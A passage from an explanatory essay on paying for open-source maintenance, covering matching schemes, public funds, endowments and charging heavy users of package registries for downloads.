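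Linux Magazine described the plan before its launch, which Wolf expected in early 2015, and noted that the snowdrift dilemma "remains to be proved relevant to funding". That still seems fair, since the guide on Snowdrift.coop's website has chapters on economics, psychology, the matching formula and its advantages, but none on how much money the formula has raised. Within a project, matching is meant to make each gift prompt others, the reverse of crowding out. But the patrons' limits still apply across projects, so a popular project could draw money away from an obscure one.

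### Public funds and endowments

A government can pay for work that isn't worth its full cost to any single user. For example, a $10 tax on each of the 5,000 firms would cover the $50,000 security review that no firm would pay for. In Germany, a public body called the Sovereign Tech Agency funds open-source software. Of the 23 projects in the study, 15 had support from at least one of the four sources checked: the agency, two donation platforms and a security fund called Alpha-Omega. The other eight, including xz, bash and the time zone database, had support from none of them.

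Those figures show where the money went but don't measure what it achieved. *SparkleShare Finds Funding* (Hall, 2026) describes a struggling file-sharing project that a grant revived, but this one case can't show what grants do on average, because people rarely write articles about grants that changed nothing.

Funders have trouble measuring upkeep too. Dawn Foster (2026), in *Funding Open Source Sustainability at CHAOSScon and FOSDEM*, reports from two conferences that funders favour short-term results because successful upkeep "often looks like nothing happened". They also find it easier to pay organizations than individuals, which is a problem because individuals run so many projects. Past security failures help make the case for public money, as with Germany's fund, so the money tends to arrive after the damage. Supporters of public funding can answer that companies do no better, since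 their money also followed Heartbleed and, as Foster notes, can steer a project toward their own interests.

Outside money can displace private gifts only if people are already giving. In the example of the two neighbours and their snowplough fund, a $30 grant raised the total by just $10 because both were already giving. The eight projects with no visible funding have few gifts to lose, but a grant might displace unpaid work. If a government hired someone to update the time zone file, Eggert might reasonably spend his evenings on something else, and the file would then gain fewer hours of work than the government paid for. The file would still be safer because its upkeep would no longer depend on one volunteer's spare time.

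An endowment invests its donations and spends only the returns, so upkeep doesn't depend on new donations each year. At a 4% return, it takes $25 million to provide $1 million a year. The Open Source Endowment wants to fund projects this way, and its director led a session titled "Is Open Source Dying?" at a 2026 conference, according to the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026).

Raising the capital for an endowment is itself a public good, and it costs far more than a year of upkeep. However, donors have to overcome the temptation to free ride only once, and a permanent fund may appeal to wealthy people who would never sponsor a compression tool. Funding would fall sharply in the short run if gifts to the endowment replaced gifts to maintainers. A $1,000 gift would pay for $40 of work this year instead of $1,000, and the endowment would take 25 years to pay out the full $1,000.

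### Charging for downloads

Unlike maintainers, registries can turn away a company that doesn't pay. Open-source code remains a public good because anyone may copy it, but the service that delivers it is not one, since access can be restricted and heavy users slow down the servers for everyone else. Those servers also cost money to run. If a company has to pay to use a registry, it can no longer free-ride on that service by withholding money.

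Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs the Java registry Maven Central, says that fewer than 1% of internet addresses account for 82% of the registry's traffic. In *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026), he describes large organizations that download the same 10,000 components a million times a month. When the registry slowed these users, their traffic took other forms. In September 2025, several registries called for tiered access, in which the biggest users would pay.

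A year later some of those users agreed. *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the signers of the September 2026 statement include GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sonatype. They wrote that they intend to take part in new funding models "as enterprise customers". This doesn't commit them to pay, and in a prisoner's dilemma a promise from the other players is no reason to contribute. The promise could matter more here, because a registry with its largest users' support can charge them with little risk that they will leave.

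In the PHP language, subscriptions to Private Packagist, a paid service for companies, help fund the public registry Packagist.org and Composer, the tool that installs its packages. This is a small precedent for funding a registry partly through paying customers, though they are paying for an extra service, not for the public downloads.

Companies could avoid a charge by downloading each package once and keeping their own copy. That would reduce the registry's income, but also its costs, and most companies should be doing it anyway. Fees would also replace some donations, because most registries now run on computing credits from a handful of sponsors, who may stop donating once they become customers. The registry would then gain only the difference between the fee and the lost donation, although a contract is easier to plan around than a donation.

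A more serious objection is that the fees would pay for servers, not for the people who write the packages. Seldo proposes that registries automatically pass a share of the fees on to maintainers. Voss argues that companies already pay firms such as JFrog, Docker and Sonatype to supply them with packages, whereas thirty years of asking for donations haven't worked. This would pay Pushkarev, whose users install core-js from npm. It would probably do little for Collin, Miller or Eggert, because xz, sudo and the time zone file mostly reach people as part of an operating system. Companies that don't download them from a registry wouldn't pay registry fees for them.
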